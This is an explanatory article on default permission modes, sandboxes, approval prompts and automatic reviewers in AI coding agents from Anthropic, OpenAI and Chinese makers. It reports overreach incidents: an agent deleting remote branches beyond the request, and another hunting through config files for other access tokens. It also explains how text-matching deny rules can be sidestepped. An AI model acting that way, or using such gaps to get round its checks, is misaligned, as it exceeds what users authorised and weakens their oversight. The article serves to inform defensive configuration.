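# Permission and human-approval defaults in AI agent products

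## What are permission and approval defaults?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, together with the software that carries out those calls. Tools let the model do more than return text. It can edit files, run commands, browse the web and send email, so a bad decision by the model can delete a database or publish a password. Companies therefore ship agents with settings that control what the agent may do without asking, what it must ask about first, and what it cannot access at all. A default is the setting that applies until the user changes it.

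### One task, call by call

A programmer starts a coding agent in a project's folder (the workspace) and types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Anthropic traces this request in the developer documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The model first makes a tool call, which is a request for the software to take one action. This call is to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. The software runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then makes two calls to read the code and its test file, one to edit `auth.ts`, and one to run `npm test` again. The tests pass, and the model ends the task with a plain text reply after five tool calls.

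The model only writes requests, and a separate program executes them or refuses to. In Claude Code, a request can go through several checks, in the order Anthropic gives. First, a hook, which is a script the developer has attached, can reject the request. Stored rules can then block it or require that a person be asked. Next, the permission mode, a named setting, determines which requests run without asking, and after that, other rules can allow particular requests. If none of these checks settles the matter, the software can pause and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action.

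After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message in place of the action's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. Blocking one route to a harmful result therefore does not necessarily prevent that result.

Anthropic's permissions guide reproduces the approval prompt for `npm test`, which shows the command, a short description and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to a mode in which a second model does the reviewing; no. The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same code repository, so a person can permanently loosen an agent's permissions without opening a settings page.

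### What can go wrong

Most of what a coding agent does in a day, such as running a test suite, is usually harmless. Permission and approval controls exist for the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* categorizes the causes of dangerous actions, and three of them matter for defaults.

An agent can misjudge what an action will affect. For example, it may mistake a shared server for a test copy, or someone else's code branch for its own.

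An agent can also overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for with no attacker involved. Anthropic's internal incident log contains several examples. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent hit a login error during a task and began searching the machine's configuration files for other access tokens. Overreach is hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving until someone asks whether the user authorised it.

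Another cause is prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message meant to make the agent follow someone other than its user. Anthropic lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal as a fourth possibility, but wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

These causes call for somewhat different defences. Telling the model to be careful is weak protection against prompt injection, because the attack targets how the model interprets its instructions, so the defence has to include something outside the model. Overreach often uses access that the user granted. For example, deleting a remote branch uses the same connection as uploading code, so a boundary that permits one may well permit the other. For mistakes, it matters a lot whether anyone can undo them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic notes that it cannot do the same for databases,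 deployments and other remote systems, so stopping before the action is most useful there.

### Reach, stopping and deciding

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture on coding agents, reduces every permission system to two questions about what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for each, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* documents a third for who answers the agent's requests. These three design questions apply well beyond Codex.

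The sandbox limits which files and network addresses a process can reach, regardless of the model's output. The operating system enforces these limits, and in Codex they also apply to any program that the agent's commands start. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop for approval. That approval can come from the user, a rule written in advance, or an automatic reviewer, which is a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user.

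One command can show that the answers are independent. Suppose the failing test needs a data file, and the model outputs a `curl` command that would download it into the workspace. Codex's standard local preset lets the agent write in the workspace but gives it no network access. Each row after the first changes one setting from that preset.

| Can the agent reach the network? | When must it stop? | Who decides? | What happens to the download |
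|---|---|---|---|
| No | When it needs to leave the sandbox | The user | Codex pauses and asks the user |
| No | When it needs to leave the sandbox | An automatic reviewer | A second model allows or blocks it |
| No | Never | Nobody, as there is no request to review | No prompt appears, and the sandbox blocks the download |
| Yes | When it needs to leave the sandbox | The user | The download runs, and no prompt appears |

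The two rows without a prompt have opposite outcomes, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much damage an agent can do. The UT Austin lecture lists the belief that more frequent prompts make a user safer as a common misunderstanding. An agent that never asks can be tightly confined. For example, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a combination of settings for automated pipelines in which Codex can only read files and never prompts. Combining the same "never" setting with a sandbox setting that removes every boundary gives Codex what OpenAI calls full access.

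The questions are still linked in practice, because a sandbox that allows routine work leaves fewer actions that need approval. OpenAI presents this as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that turning on automatic review changes only the reviewer, while Codex keeps the same file and network limits and the same approval policy.

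Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. Defaults differed widely. Aider, an open-source coding agent, provided no sandbox, while Codex ran in a container with no network access. Wang and colleagues call these approaches default-open and default-closed. They consider default-open frictionless but prone to incidents, and default-closed safe but obstructive.

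### Rules and modes

A permission rule is a stored instruction about a class of actions. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching calls run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. Codex has similar rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside its sandbox. In May, OpenAI (2026) described using these rules for its own staff's agents, including one that lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval.

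When several rules match the same call, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific the others are. Anthropic gives the example of a deny rule on every command that begins with `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud. That rule still blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if the user adds an allow rule for that specific command.

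Permission rules are more reliable than instructions typed into the conversation, because an instruction such as "never push to the server" influences what the model attempts, while rules restrict the software that executes its calls. But rules about commands work by matching text, so a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` misses the same operation written with an option between `git` and `push`. Similarly, a rule against reading a certain file blocks the agent's file-reading tool and the common commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. The UT Austin lecture describes such deny rules as guardrails against accidents and relies on the sandbox for a firm boundary.

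Writing a rule for every case would be tedious, so products bundle common choices about what to allow into permission modes. These usually range from a read-only mode, through modes that ask before some actions, to bypass mode, where the agent acts without approval prompts or an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six for Claude Code. The right-hand column below shows how each mode handles the five calls in the failing-test example for a user with no stored rules and no sandbox.

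| Mode | What runs without asking the user | The failing-test example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading, and commands that the automatic reviewer approves where one is available | The agent reads the files; the edit waits until the user approves a plan |
| Manual | Reading only | Three prompts: the edit and both test runs |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Two prompts, one for each test run |
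| Auto | Everything that passes the automatic reviewer's checks | No prompts; the reviewer checks both test runs |
| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance | No prompts; the software refuses the edit and both test runs |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | No prompts and no review |

In Manual mode, a user who answers the first test-run prompt with "don't ask again" gets two prompts instead of three. "Don't ask" mode is among the strictest, despite its name, because the software refuses every action that would otherwise trigger a prompt. Anthropic intends it for automated pipelines where nobody is present to answer.

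Modes set a baseline, and rules can tighten it. In Claude Code's bypass mode, deny rules still block actions and ask rules still prompt the user, but allow rules have no effect. Claude Code also prompts for or refuses a few other actions in this mode, such as commands it recognises as deleting the user's home directory, unless the user has switched the check off. Even so, Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers, and warns that it gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions.

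### Defaults and options

An option is a control that does nothing until someone turns it on. Claude Code has a sandbox for the commands it runs, but it is off by default, according to the UT Austin lecture. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. Both makers can truthfully advertise a sandbox, but a new Claude Code user would be wrong to assume that the agent cannot leave the project folder.

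In Claude Code's settings files, the value `default` means Manual mode, even though most users no longer get that mode by default. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless something else selects a different mode.

Several things can override the built-in default. A new terminal session takes its mode from an instruction typed at launch, then from a settings file if there is no such instruction, and from the built-in default only if neither sets it. Organisations can also impose managed settings that their members cannot override. OpenAI does this for its own employees, who may run Codex in a read-only or workspace-limited sandbox but not without a sandbox. A person who types no launch instruction, edits no settings file and has no administrator gets the maker's defaults on all three design questions.

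Until August 2026, a new Claude Code session started in Manual mode, and the user answered the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Users who had chosen another mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Users who had not chosen a mode got a notice, and unless they switched back, a second model reviewed the actions they had been approving themselves.

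The share of people who keep every default is harder to estimate. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a command. The remaining 38% had done neither. Those figures describe developers, who are more used to editing settings files than most people. The share who never change a permission setting is probably larger among people who use an agent in a chat window or a browser.

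## What can Claude Code and Codex do without asking?

Claude Code and Codex began with opposite designs. Claude Code asked a person before every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative". Codex let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and asked for approval when it needed to act outside it. By late 2026 neither product shows a new user many prompts during routine work, because a second model now does most of the approving in Claude Code and the sandbox limits the damage an unapproved command can do in Codex.

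### Claude Code's six modes

Claude Code's Manual mode keeps the original design. As of early December 2026, an agent in this mode can read files inside the workspace without a prompt, and do a few other things such as starting a helper agent. Claude Code also treats a fixed set of shell commands as read-only, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, and runs them without asking in every mode. In Manual mode, however, it still prompts the user if it cannot fully parse one of these commands or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

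Claude Code prompts less often as the user chooses "don't ask again". According to Anthropic, giving that answer for several chained commands can save up to five permanent rules at once. The equivalent answer for a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

As of September 2026, the commands Claude Code could run inside the workspace without asking in Accept edits mode included `rm`, so it could delete project files. Anthropic suggests this mode for people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one.

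Where auto mode is available, plan mode offers an option that both approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode. Choosing it can replace every later prompt with automatic review. Plan mode also does not block edits in sessions that the user launched with bypass mode available. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit, the edit runs. In October, Anthropic added a one-time note to warn users about this.

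Auto mode first applies any stored rule that matches a call. If no rule matches, reads and file edits inside the workspace go ahead, and the automatic reviewer handles nearly everything else. An agent on default settings can therefore rewrite almost any file in the project before a person or a second model has looked at the edit. Since 23 September, read-only shell commands also wait for the reviewer when it runs on Anthropic's servers, but ordinary edits do not.

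The first time the agent's file tools try to read outside the workspace, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads, and a plain yes allows all later ones. Scripted and background sessions allow these reads without asking.

Anthropic writes the policy that determines what the reviewer allows. In September 2026, the policy allowed the agent to install the packages that a project lists, make read-only web requests, and send a password stored in the project to the service it belongs to. Among many other actions, it blocked deploying to production, running code just downloaded from the internet, discarding uncommitted work, and destroying files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

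Anthropic has changed auto mode's policy often. Before version 2.1.203, the reviewer blocked any direct push to a repository's default branch, which is the main shared copy of the code. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, although it judges branches with names like `production` separately and still checks what the push contains. Other changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.1.200 began blocking the removal of tests that guard security features, and version 2.1.257 began blocking requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. Someone who stayed in auto mode from spring to autumn worked under several different defaults, so an assessment of the mode means little unless it gives the version number.

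On 6 November Anthropic added the `denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting, which refuses calls that would otherwise leave a terminal session waiting for an answer. This gives other modes much of the strictness of Don't ask mode.

To use bypass mode, the user has to enable it at launch or in settings and accept responsibility once in a warning dialog. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode from the administrator account unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not offer bypass mode.

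### Rules, protected paths and dangerous deletions

Claude Code checks deny rules first and allow rules last, and it applies deny and ask rules more broadly than allow rules. A chain of commands runs without a prompt only if every part is permitted, but a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part, even one nested inside another command. A deny rule on `rm` still works when the agent sets a variable in front of the command, whereas an allow rule works only if Claude Code recognises that variable as safe.

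A deny rule that names a whole tool, rather than a command, removes the tool from the model's view, so the model cannot try to call it.

Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Anthropic found that 43% of active terminal users had such a rule for a language interpreter in June 2026, and another 5% had one allowing every shell command. For those users, switching from Manual to auto mode added a check to commands that had been running without one.

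Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths for files that need extra care because other programs act on them later. For example, a terminal runs the commands in `.bashrc` each time it opens, and `.git` holds a repository's history and settings. The list also covers editor settings, package-manager settings and Claude Code's own `.claude` folder. In June, Anthropic (2026) added more start-up and build files that can run code, and made Claude Code ask before writing to them even in Accept edits mode. An allow rule in a settings file does not override this check.

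Claude Code has a separate list of critical paths for deletions: the root of the disk, its top-level folders, the user's home folder, and the workspace and its parent folders. It gives the same treatment to a command that would delete from the root if a variable were empty. The table shows how each mode handled both lists in September 2026.

| Mode | Writing to a protected path | Deleting a critical path |
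|---|---|---|
| Manual and Accept edits | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Plan, without bypass available | Goes to the automatic reviewer if there is one, otherwise asks | Goes to the automatic reviewer if there is one, otherwise asks |
| Auto | Goes to the automatic reviewer | Goes to the automatic reviewer |
| Don't ask | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bypass | Goes ahead | Asks the user |

Anthropic includes critical deletions in a list of actions that no mode approves automatically. The wording is a little generous, since in auto mode the reviewer could approve one with no person involved. The list also contains:

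- any call that matches an ask rule
- calls to outside services for which the organisation requires approval
- tools whose purpose is to get an answer from the user
- certain messages between a user's own sessions
- reads or writes outside the workspace, if the user has turned on the settings that block them

A prompt can hold up an unattended session for hours, so Anthropic has made Claude Code refuse dangerous deletions in bypass mode if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes. Claude Code then suggests that the model rewrite the command. This behavior began on 23 September, and since 22 October Claude Code has refused immediately in the desktop app and VS Code.

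On 1 October Anthropic introduced mods, plugins that can change how Claude Code itself behaves. From 9 November, according to Anthropic, a mod's tool calls raise no approval prompt, even if they match an ask rule. Deny rules and organisation policy still apply to them. The same release lets mods that the agent writes turn on without the user's approval in auto and bypass modes. A deny rule is therefore now a better way to protect something important than an ask rule.

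### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, and Manual stayed the default. In the first week of June it extended the mode to Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, three cloud platforms that sell access to Anthropic's models, but users there had to set an environment variable to turn it on. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026), published the next day on the Japanese company's developer blog, lists the removal of the environment variable requirement among the release's main changes for cloud customers.

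Users had to choose auto mode until 14 August, when Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic supported the change with a trial in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Defaults that an organisation managed did not change, according to Anthropic (2026). Enterprise, API-key and cloud-platform customers stayed on Manual so that administrators had time to review the switch.

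Anthropic ended that grace period in two steps, making auto mode the default for interactive sessions on third-party platforms on 25 September and on every plan and provider on 28 September, with version 2.1.283. Its August announcement still describes auto mode as opt-in for Enterprise and cloud customers, but that is no longer true for Claude Code.

| Who starts the session, with no mode set | Before 14 August | 14 August to 24 September | From 28 September |
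|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Team user | Manual | Auto | Auto |
| Enterprise or API-key user | Manual | Manual | Auto |
| User on Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry | Manual | Manual | Auto |
| Script on Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry | Manual | Manual | Auto from 29 September, Manual again from 16 October |

The first three rows describe interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. An Enterprise employee can still start in Manual if an administrator has chosen that mode or disabled auto mode, if the installed version is too old, or if the session's model does not support auto mode. In September, Anthropic supported auto mode on the three cloud platforms only for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or later, and the Fable models.

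On 29 September Anthropic changed the default for scripted Claude Code runs on third-party platforms to auto mode, and on 16 October it changed the default back to Manual. Scripted runs usually have nobody to answer a permission prompt, so a script that completed its task in auto mode could have actions refused in Manual. Naming the mode in the launch command avoids this problem.

Claude Code's VS Code extension saves the user's last choice of mode if it was Manual, Accept edits or Auto. The desktop app's coding tab saves the choice separately for each folder. In September, Claude Code's cloud sessions offered only Accept edits, Plan and Auto, and approved file edits in advance in every mode, so users who wanted to approve each edit had to work locally.

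Anthropic also restricts what a downloaded project's settings files can change. Claude Code ignores any setting in them that would start a session in auto or bypass mode, though in the terminal they can still set other starting modes, including Accept edits. Classmethod notes that, as of version 2.1.207, Claude Code no longer reads the reviewer's configuration from a repository's local settings file, so users have to keep it in their personal settings.

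### Codex works inside a boundary

In June 2026, OpenAI documented three sandbox modes for Codex on a user's computer. Read-only lets the agent look at files. Workspace-write also lets it edit files and run commands in the workspace. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the file and network limits.

Codex's approval policy has four options. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a known-safe set. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under `never`, it does not ask. The granular policy keeps some categories of prompt and automatically rejects the others. The table gives the main combinations OpenAI lists.

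| Sandbox | Approval policy | What runs without asking | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | `on-request` | Reading files | Edits, commands and network access |
| Read-only | `never` | Reading files | Nothing; Codex cannot do more than read |
| Workspace-write | `untrusted` | Reading and editing files, and known-safe commands | Other commands |
| Workspace-write | `on-request` | Reading, editing and running commands in the workspace | Edits outside the workspace, and network access |
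| Full access | `never` | Everything | Nothing |

The fourth row is OpenAI's Auto preset. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it doesn't use a second model by default. When Codex needs approval, the request goes to the user, because the reviewer setting defaults to `user`. Even with the automatic reviewer switched on, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. OpenAI says requests to control a desktop application go to the user under either setting.

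The default also depends on the folder. At launch, Codex checks whether the folder is under version control, meaning a tool such as git keeps a history of changes. If it is, Codex recommends the Auto preset; otherwise it recommends read-only, presumably because edits would be harder to undo. Depending on the setup, Codex may also stay in read-only until the user confirms that they trust the folder. This matters most for newly downloaded code, since a hostile project could contain instructions aimed at the agent.

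In workspace-write mode, Codex can write to the workspace except for `.git`, its own `.codex` folder and a folder called `.agents`, which are read-only along with all their contents. A commit needs approval because it writes to `.git`. Claude Code's list of protected paths is much longer, but some of its entries are shell start-up files such as `.bashrc`, which normally sit in the user's home folder, where the Codex sandbox already prevents writing. The main difference is in project files. Claude Code protects `.vscode` and `.npmrc`, for example, and neither was on OpenAI's June list.

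Codex can search the web by default, even though the commands it runs have no network access. It searches an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages unless the user changes the setting or uses full access mode. OpenAI uses the index to reduce exposure to prompt injection, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

When a user turns on network access for commands in Codex, those commands can connect to any address. A separate filter, also off by default, can limit traffic to listed addresses. When the filter is on, it blocks every outside destination until the user allows some, and it blocks most connections to the local network. If an address matches both an allow entry and a deny entry, the filter blocks it.

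For connected apps, Codex relies on how each app labels its own tools. It always asks for approval before using a tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. It can also ask about tools labeled as having side effects. If an app developer forgets to label a deletion tool as destructive, Codex is not guaranteed to ask before using it.

The cloud version of Codex runs in a container on OpenAI's servers, so it cannot access the user's computer. During setup, it can use the network to install the software the project needs, and it has access to any passwords or keys the user has configured. OpenAI then removes those secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. When the agent reads text that may be hostile, it therefore no longer has the configured secrets and, by default, has no connection for sending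 data out.

The two products' defaults interrupt the user at different points. Codex asks before installing a project's listed packages or pushing finished code, because both normally need the network. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer's policy allows both. Codex runs the project's own test command without review and relies on the sandbox, whereas Claude Code sends the command to its reviewer and, if approved, runs it without a sandbox. The safer approach depends on the threat. Codex's protects better against a command that tries to send data out, while Claude Code's can catch a command that stays inside the project but goes against what the user asked for.

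### What an administrator can forbid

Both products have managed settings that let a company apply one policy to everyone. In Claude Code, `defaultMode` sets the mode in which sessions start, and `disableAutoMode` removes auto mode from the menu. If an administrator sets only `defaultMode`, an employee whose terminal opens in Manual can still switch to auto with a keystroke. In VS Code, as of September, the extension's own settings and the mode the employee had last picked overrode `defaultMode`.

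Disabling auto mode prevents its use. A session launched in auto mode starts in Manual instead, and since version 2.1.251, a running session also leaves auto mode when the administrator's setting arrives. A third setting, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, blocks bypass mode in the same way. Users can also disable either mode in their own settings files, but only an administrator's managed setting prevents users from removing the restriction.

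Codex uses lists of permitted values. An administrator writes a requirements file that names the sandbox modes and reviewers that employees may use.

| Aim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid running without checks | Set `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Leave full access out of `allowed_sandbox_modes` |
| Keep approvals with people | Set `disableAutoMode` and `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Permit only `user` in `allowed_approvals_reviewers` |
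| Block particular commands | Managed deny rules | Command rules that forbid them |
| Control web searches | Managed deny rule on the search tool | Permit only cached results in `allowed_web_search_modes` |

If OpenAI introduces a new sandbox mode, an organisation that has listed its permitted modes will not get the new one until somebody adds it to the list. Claude Code's settings prohibit particular modes, so an administrator has to notice a new mode and disable it. In the September change, for example, an Enterprise organisation that had set neither `defaultMode` nor `disableAutoMode` moved from human approval to automatic review when its members updated the software.

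Anthropic tightened the enforcement of managed settings in the autumn. Since 29 September, a project's settings can no longer turn off or widen a sandbox that an administrator requires. On 31 October, settings that Team and Enterprise members receive from Anthropic's servers began to apply without the member's approval. Claude Code also now rejects a stored copy of these settings if it cannot verify it.

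The setup OpenAI uses internally, which it described in May, is stricter than the public defaults in some ways and looser in others. It rules out full access and limits web searches to the cached index. But the automatic reviewer answers requests to leave the sandbox, and the agent can write anywhere in a `~/development` folder, which could hold many other projects. Staff agents also have some network access. The published configuration allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. Rules also let the agent leave the sandbox, without asking, to inspect the company's server clusters.

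OpenAI combines these permissions with logs of Codex prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When security software flags something odd on an employee's machine, an AI system reads the logs to work out what the employee had asked Codex to do, then passes its analysis to the security team. The public version of Codex does not export such logs by default.

Anthropic also uses automatic review internally, with auto mode as the default for all staff Claude Code sessions. By the end of September, auto mode was also the default for customers. In June, OpenAI's public documentation still described approval requests as going to the user, although a model was already reviewing most of its own engineers' requests.

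## How do Chinese agent products set their defaults?

By default, the main Chinese coding agents require a person to approve most changes, roughly as Claude Code did before August 2026. In the terminal, Alibaba's Qwen Code and Qoder, Moonshot AI's Kimi Code and Tencent's CodeBuddy Code all read project files without asking, but ask before editing a file or running most commands. None of their guides describes a sandbox that is enabled by default, so a new user's main protection is reading the prompts carefully.

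| Product and surface | Starting mode | What runs without asking | Sandbox for a new user | Least restricted mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code 0.17.0, terminal | Default | Reading | Off | YOLO |
| Qoder, terminal, October 2026 | Default | Safe reads and internal actions | Not documented | Bypass permissions, also called YOLO |
| Qoder, app (undated guide) | Ask for approval | Reading and editing in the workspace, and read-only commands | Not documented | Full access |
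| Qoder, code editor, November 2026 | Not documented | Routine commands, in Agent Mode | Only in Experts Mode | Experts Mode |
| Kimi Code, terminal, November 2026 | Always Ask | Read-only operations | Not documented | Never Ask |
| CodeBuddy Code, terminal (undated guide) | Default | Reading in trusted folders | Off | Bypass permissions |

The Qwen Code row may be out of date. Qwen Code's *Release v0.23.2*, which was out by 9 September 2026, changed at least one default by turning on built-in web search for customers of some Alibaba ModelStudio plans.

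### What a new user has to approve

Kimi Code has the simplest rule, which is to ask the user about each action that isn't read-only, according to its *Interaction and input*. The user can approve a call once or approve the same kind of call for the rest of the session. Users can add a permanent allow rule only in a configuration file, not through an approval prompt. CodeBuddy Code is closer to Claude Code in this respect. Its "Yes, don't ask again" option saves an allow rule for commands that begin the same way, according to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*.

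Qwen Code sessions start in Default mode, which asks before every edit and shell command, according to the settings reference and most of the *Approval Mode* guide. One line near the end of the guide contradicts this by labelling the mode that accepts edits automatically as the "default mode". Alibaba later changed Default's label in the menus to "Ask permissions", partly to match Claude Code's name for the equivalent mode, according to a Qwen Code newsletter. The value in the settings file is still `default`.

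Qoder's defaults differ between its app, terminal version and code editor. In the app, according to Qoder's *Access Permissions*, the agent can edit files in the workspace without approval but needs approval for internet access and for any command that isn't read-only. The terminal version also requires approval for edits. In the code editor, Agent Mode runs "routine development commands" without approval, including `npm install`, which downloads and installs packages. The same person could therefore have to approve package installations in the app but not in the editor.

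Agent Mode pauses for deletions, disk operations, permission changes, network configuration and commands on the user's own blocklist. Its examples of routine commands also include `python test.py`, which runs whatever that file contains, including code the agent has just written. A deletion inside the script would not be visible in the command. Qoder also has a model judge the meaning of each command, which could catch such a deletion, but Alibaba gives no figures for how often it does.

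### Sandboxes that start switched off

Qwen Code derives from Gemini CLI, Google's open-source terminal agent, and the link is clearest in its sandbox. In March 2026, Qwen Code's earlier sandbox guide still listed `GEMINI_SANDBOX` as the variable for turning the sandbox on. By version 0.17.0 the variable was `QWEN_SANDBOX`, but the sandbox's behaviour had hardly changed. In both versions the user has to turn the sandbox on, and on a Mac the standard profile then blocks writes outside the project but leaves the network open, according to Qwen Code's later sandbox guide. This protects against stray writes but does little to stop a command from sending data out, which Codex blocks by default.

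Alibaba has made larger changes to approvals. Version 0.16.0 of Qwen Code added an automatic reviewer, presented as a way to reduce interruptions. As in Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer does not check edits inside the workspace or the read-only tools on a fixed list in Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, and control returns to the user after three blocks in a row. If Qwen Code cannot contact the reviewer, it blocks the action, and after two such failures it asks the user about the next call. As of version 0.17.0, users had to choose this mode themselves.

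Tencent lists approval fatigue among its reasons for offering a sandbox in CodeBuddy Code, but new users get approval prompts by default and have to turn on the sandbox with a command. CodeBuddy's *Bash Sandbox* lets commands write in the current folder and read most of the computer, and CodeBuddy asks before a command contacts a new domain. CodeBuddy still asks before running sandboxed commands unless the user has also chosen the mode that accepts edits and turned on a separate auto-approval setting.

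CodeBuddy's sandbox offers less protection in bypass mode than its guide suggests elsewhere. Tencent writes that the sandbox keeps a system secure even if prompt injection takes control of the agent. Since version 2.90, however, a command in bypass mode can leave the sandbox without the user's approval if CodeBuddy rates its risk as medium or lower. Tencent's examples of high-risk commands are deleting the whole disk and opening system folders to every user. Neither involves sending data out, so it is unclear whether uploading a private file would trigger a prompt. Codex's "never ask" setting is stricter, because a command that needs to leave the sandbox fails.

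Qoder's code editor has an unusual Experts Mode, which sandboxes only the commands that Qoder considers dangerous and runs them without approval. All other commands run directly on the computer, even if they are on the user's blocklist. A dangerous command that Qoder rates as routine therefore runs without a prompt or a sandbox. A mistaken risk rating matters less in Codex, which sandboxes commands by default whether or not they look dangerous.

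Inside Qoder's sandbox, commands can write only to the workspace and cannot access sensitive folders such as `~/.ssh`, which holds login keys. If a command fails because of these limits, the agent can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. On Linux the sandbox requires a separate program, and if the user declines to install it, Qoder shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Alibaba warns that the Windows version cannot fully stop a deliberate attack.

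### "YOLO" and "Auto" change meaning between products

YOLO, short for "you only live once", is the usual nickname for a mode without approvals. Qwen Code's YOLO mode approves every tool call, but Kimi Code uses the name for its middle permission setting. Typing `kimi --yolo` starts a mode Moonshot now calls Ask When Needed, which runs ordinary edits and commands without asking but still asks before opening password files or running commands such as `rm -rf`.

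Kimi Code's `--auto` is the more permissive flag. It starts Never Ask mode, which runs even commands to delete files or shut down the machine without asking for approval. In Claude Code, Qwen Code and Qoder's terminal version, "auto" means that a second model reviews actions. Moonshot describes no such reviewer, so a Claude Code user who assumes that "auto" means the same thing in Kimi Code would lose a check without noticing. Kimi Code's new mode names are much clearer, but its flags still use the old ones.

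Moonshot's warnings don't match this order of risk. Kimi Code's *kimi Command* has a boxed warning to use `--yolo` only in trusted folders, but no equivalent box for `--auto`. In late October, *kimi Command* also said that Never Ask mode waits for the user to review a plan, but by mid-November the general guide said that the mode approves plans automatically. Moonshot may have changed the behaviour in between. Until the guides agree, users can't rely on plan review as a last check in that mode.

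The other makers warn about their least restricted modes more directly:

- Alibaba tells Qwen Code users that YOLO can run any command with their own terminal permissions, and that they should back up important files first. Qwen Code also prints a security warning when a script uses YOLO without a sandbox, though a setting can silence it.
- Qoder advises against Full access for unfamiliar code, untrusted web content, production systems or tasks involving secrets, unless unrestricted execution is necessary and someone is monitoring it.
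- Tencent recommends skipping CodeBuddy's permission checks only in a sandbox with no network access, according to CodeBuddy's *CLI Reference*.

Two of these modes keep some protection. According to Qoder's *Permissions*, the terminal version still requires approval before a command deletes the home folder, the working folder or the root of the disk, and the prompt has no "always allow" option. CodeBuddy requires approval for commands classified as catastrophic, and its deny and ask rules can still stop other actions. Alibaba documents no similar exceptions for Qwen Code's YOLO mode.

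Bypass mode is also easy to turn on in Qoder's terminal version. Pressing Ctrl+Y turns it on during a session in any folder the user has trusted, without the advance set-up that Claude Code requires.

### A script can get a different default

Moonshot's Kimi Code asks for approval by default in interactive sessions, but not when a script runs it. Typing `kimi` starts a session that prompts the user for every edit, while `kimi -p` followed by a task runs with the permissions of Never Ask mode, and only deny rules limit what the agent does. Kimi Code rejects the `--yolo` and `--plan` flags in such a run, so the user cannot choose a stricter mode that way. It is therefore safer to write deny rules before scheduling Kimi Code to run overnight.

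Qoder, by contrast, blocks any scripted action that would otherwise trigger an approval prompt. Its guide shows how to approve a narrow set of actions in advance, such as reading files and running `git status`. Even in bypass mode, Qoder blocks scripted runs from deleting the home folder or the root of the disk unless the developer has attached a script that explicitly allows it.

CodeBuddy's two guides give different advice on permissions. According to the command reference, a scripted run must use `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for any action that needs authorisation, and even its example of writing a commit message includes the flag. This seems a poor habit to teach, since the user removes nearly every check to get one small task done. The permission guide describes a safer method in which the user approves particular tools at launch and CodeBuddy refuses the rest. The command reference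 may be older, since it lists fewer modes than the permission guide mentions.

### Rules, administrators and downloaded projects

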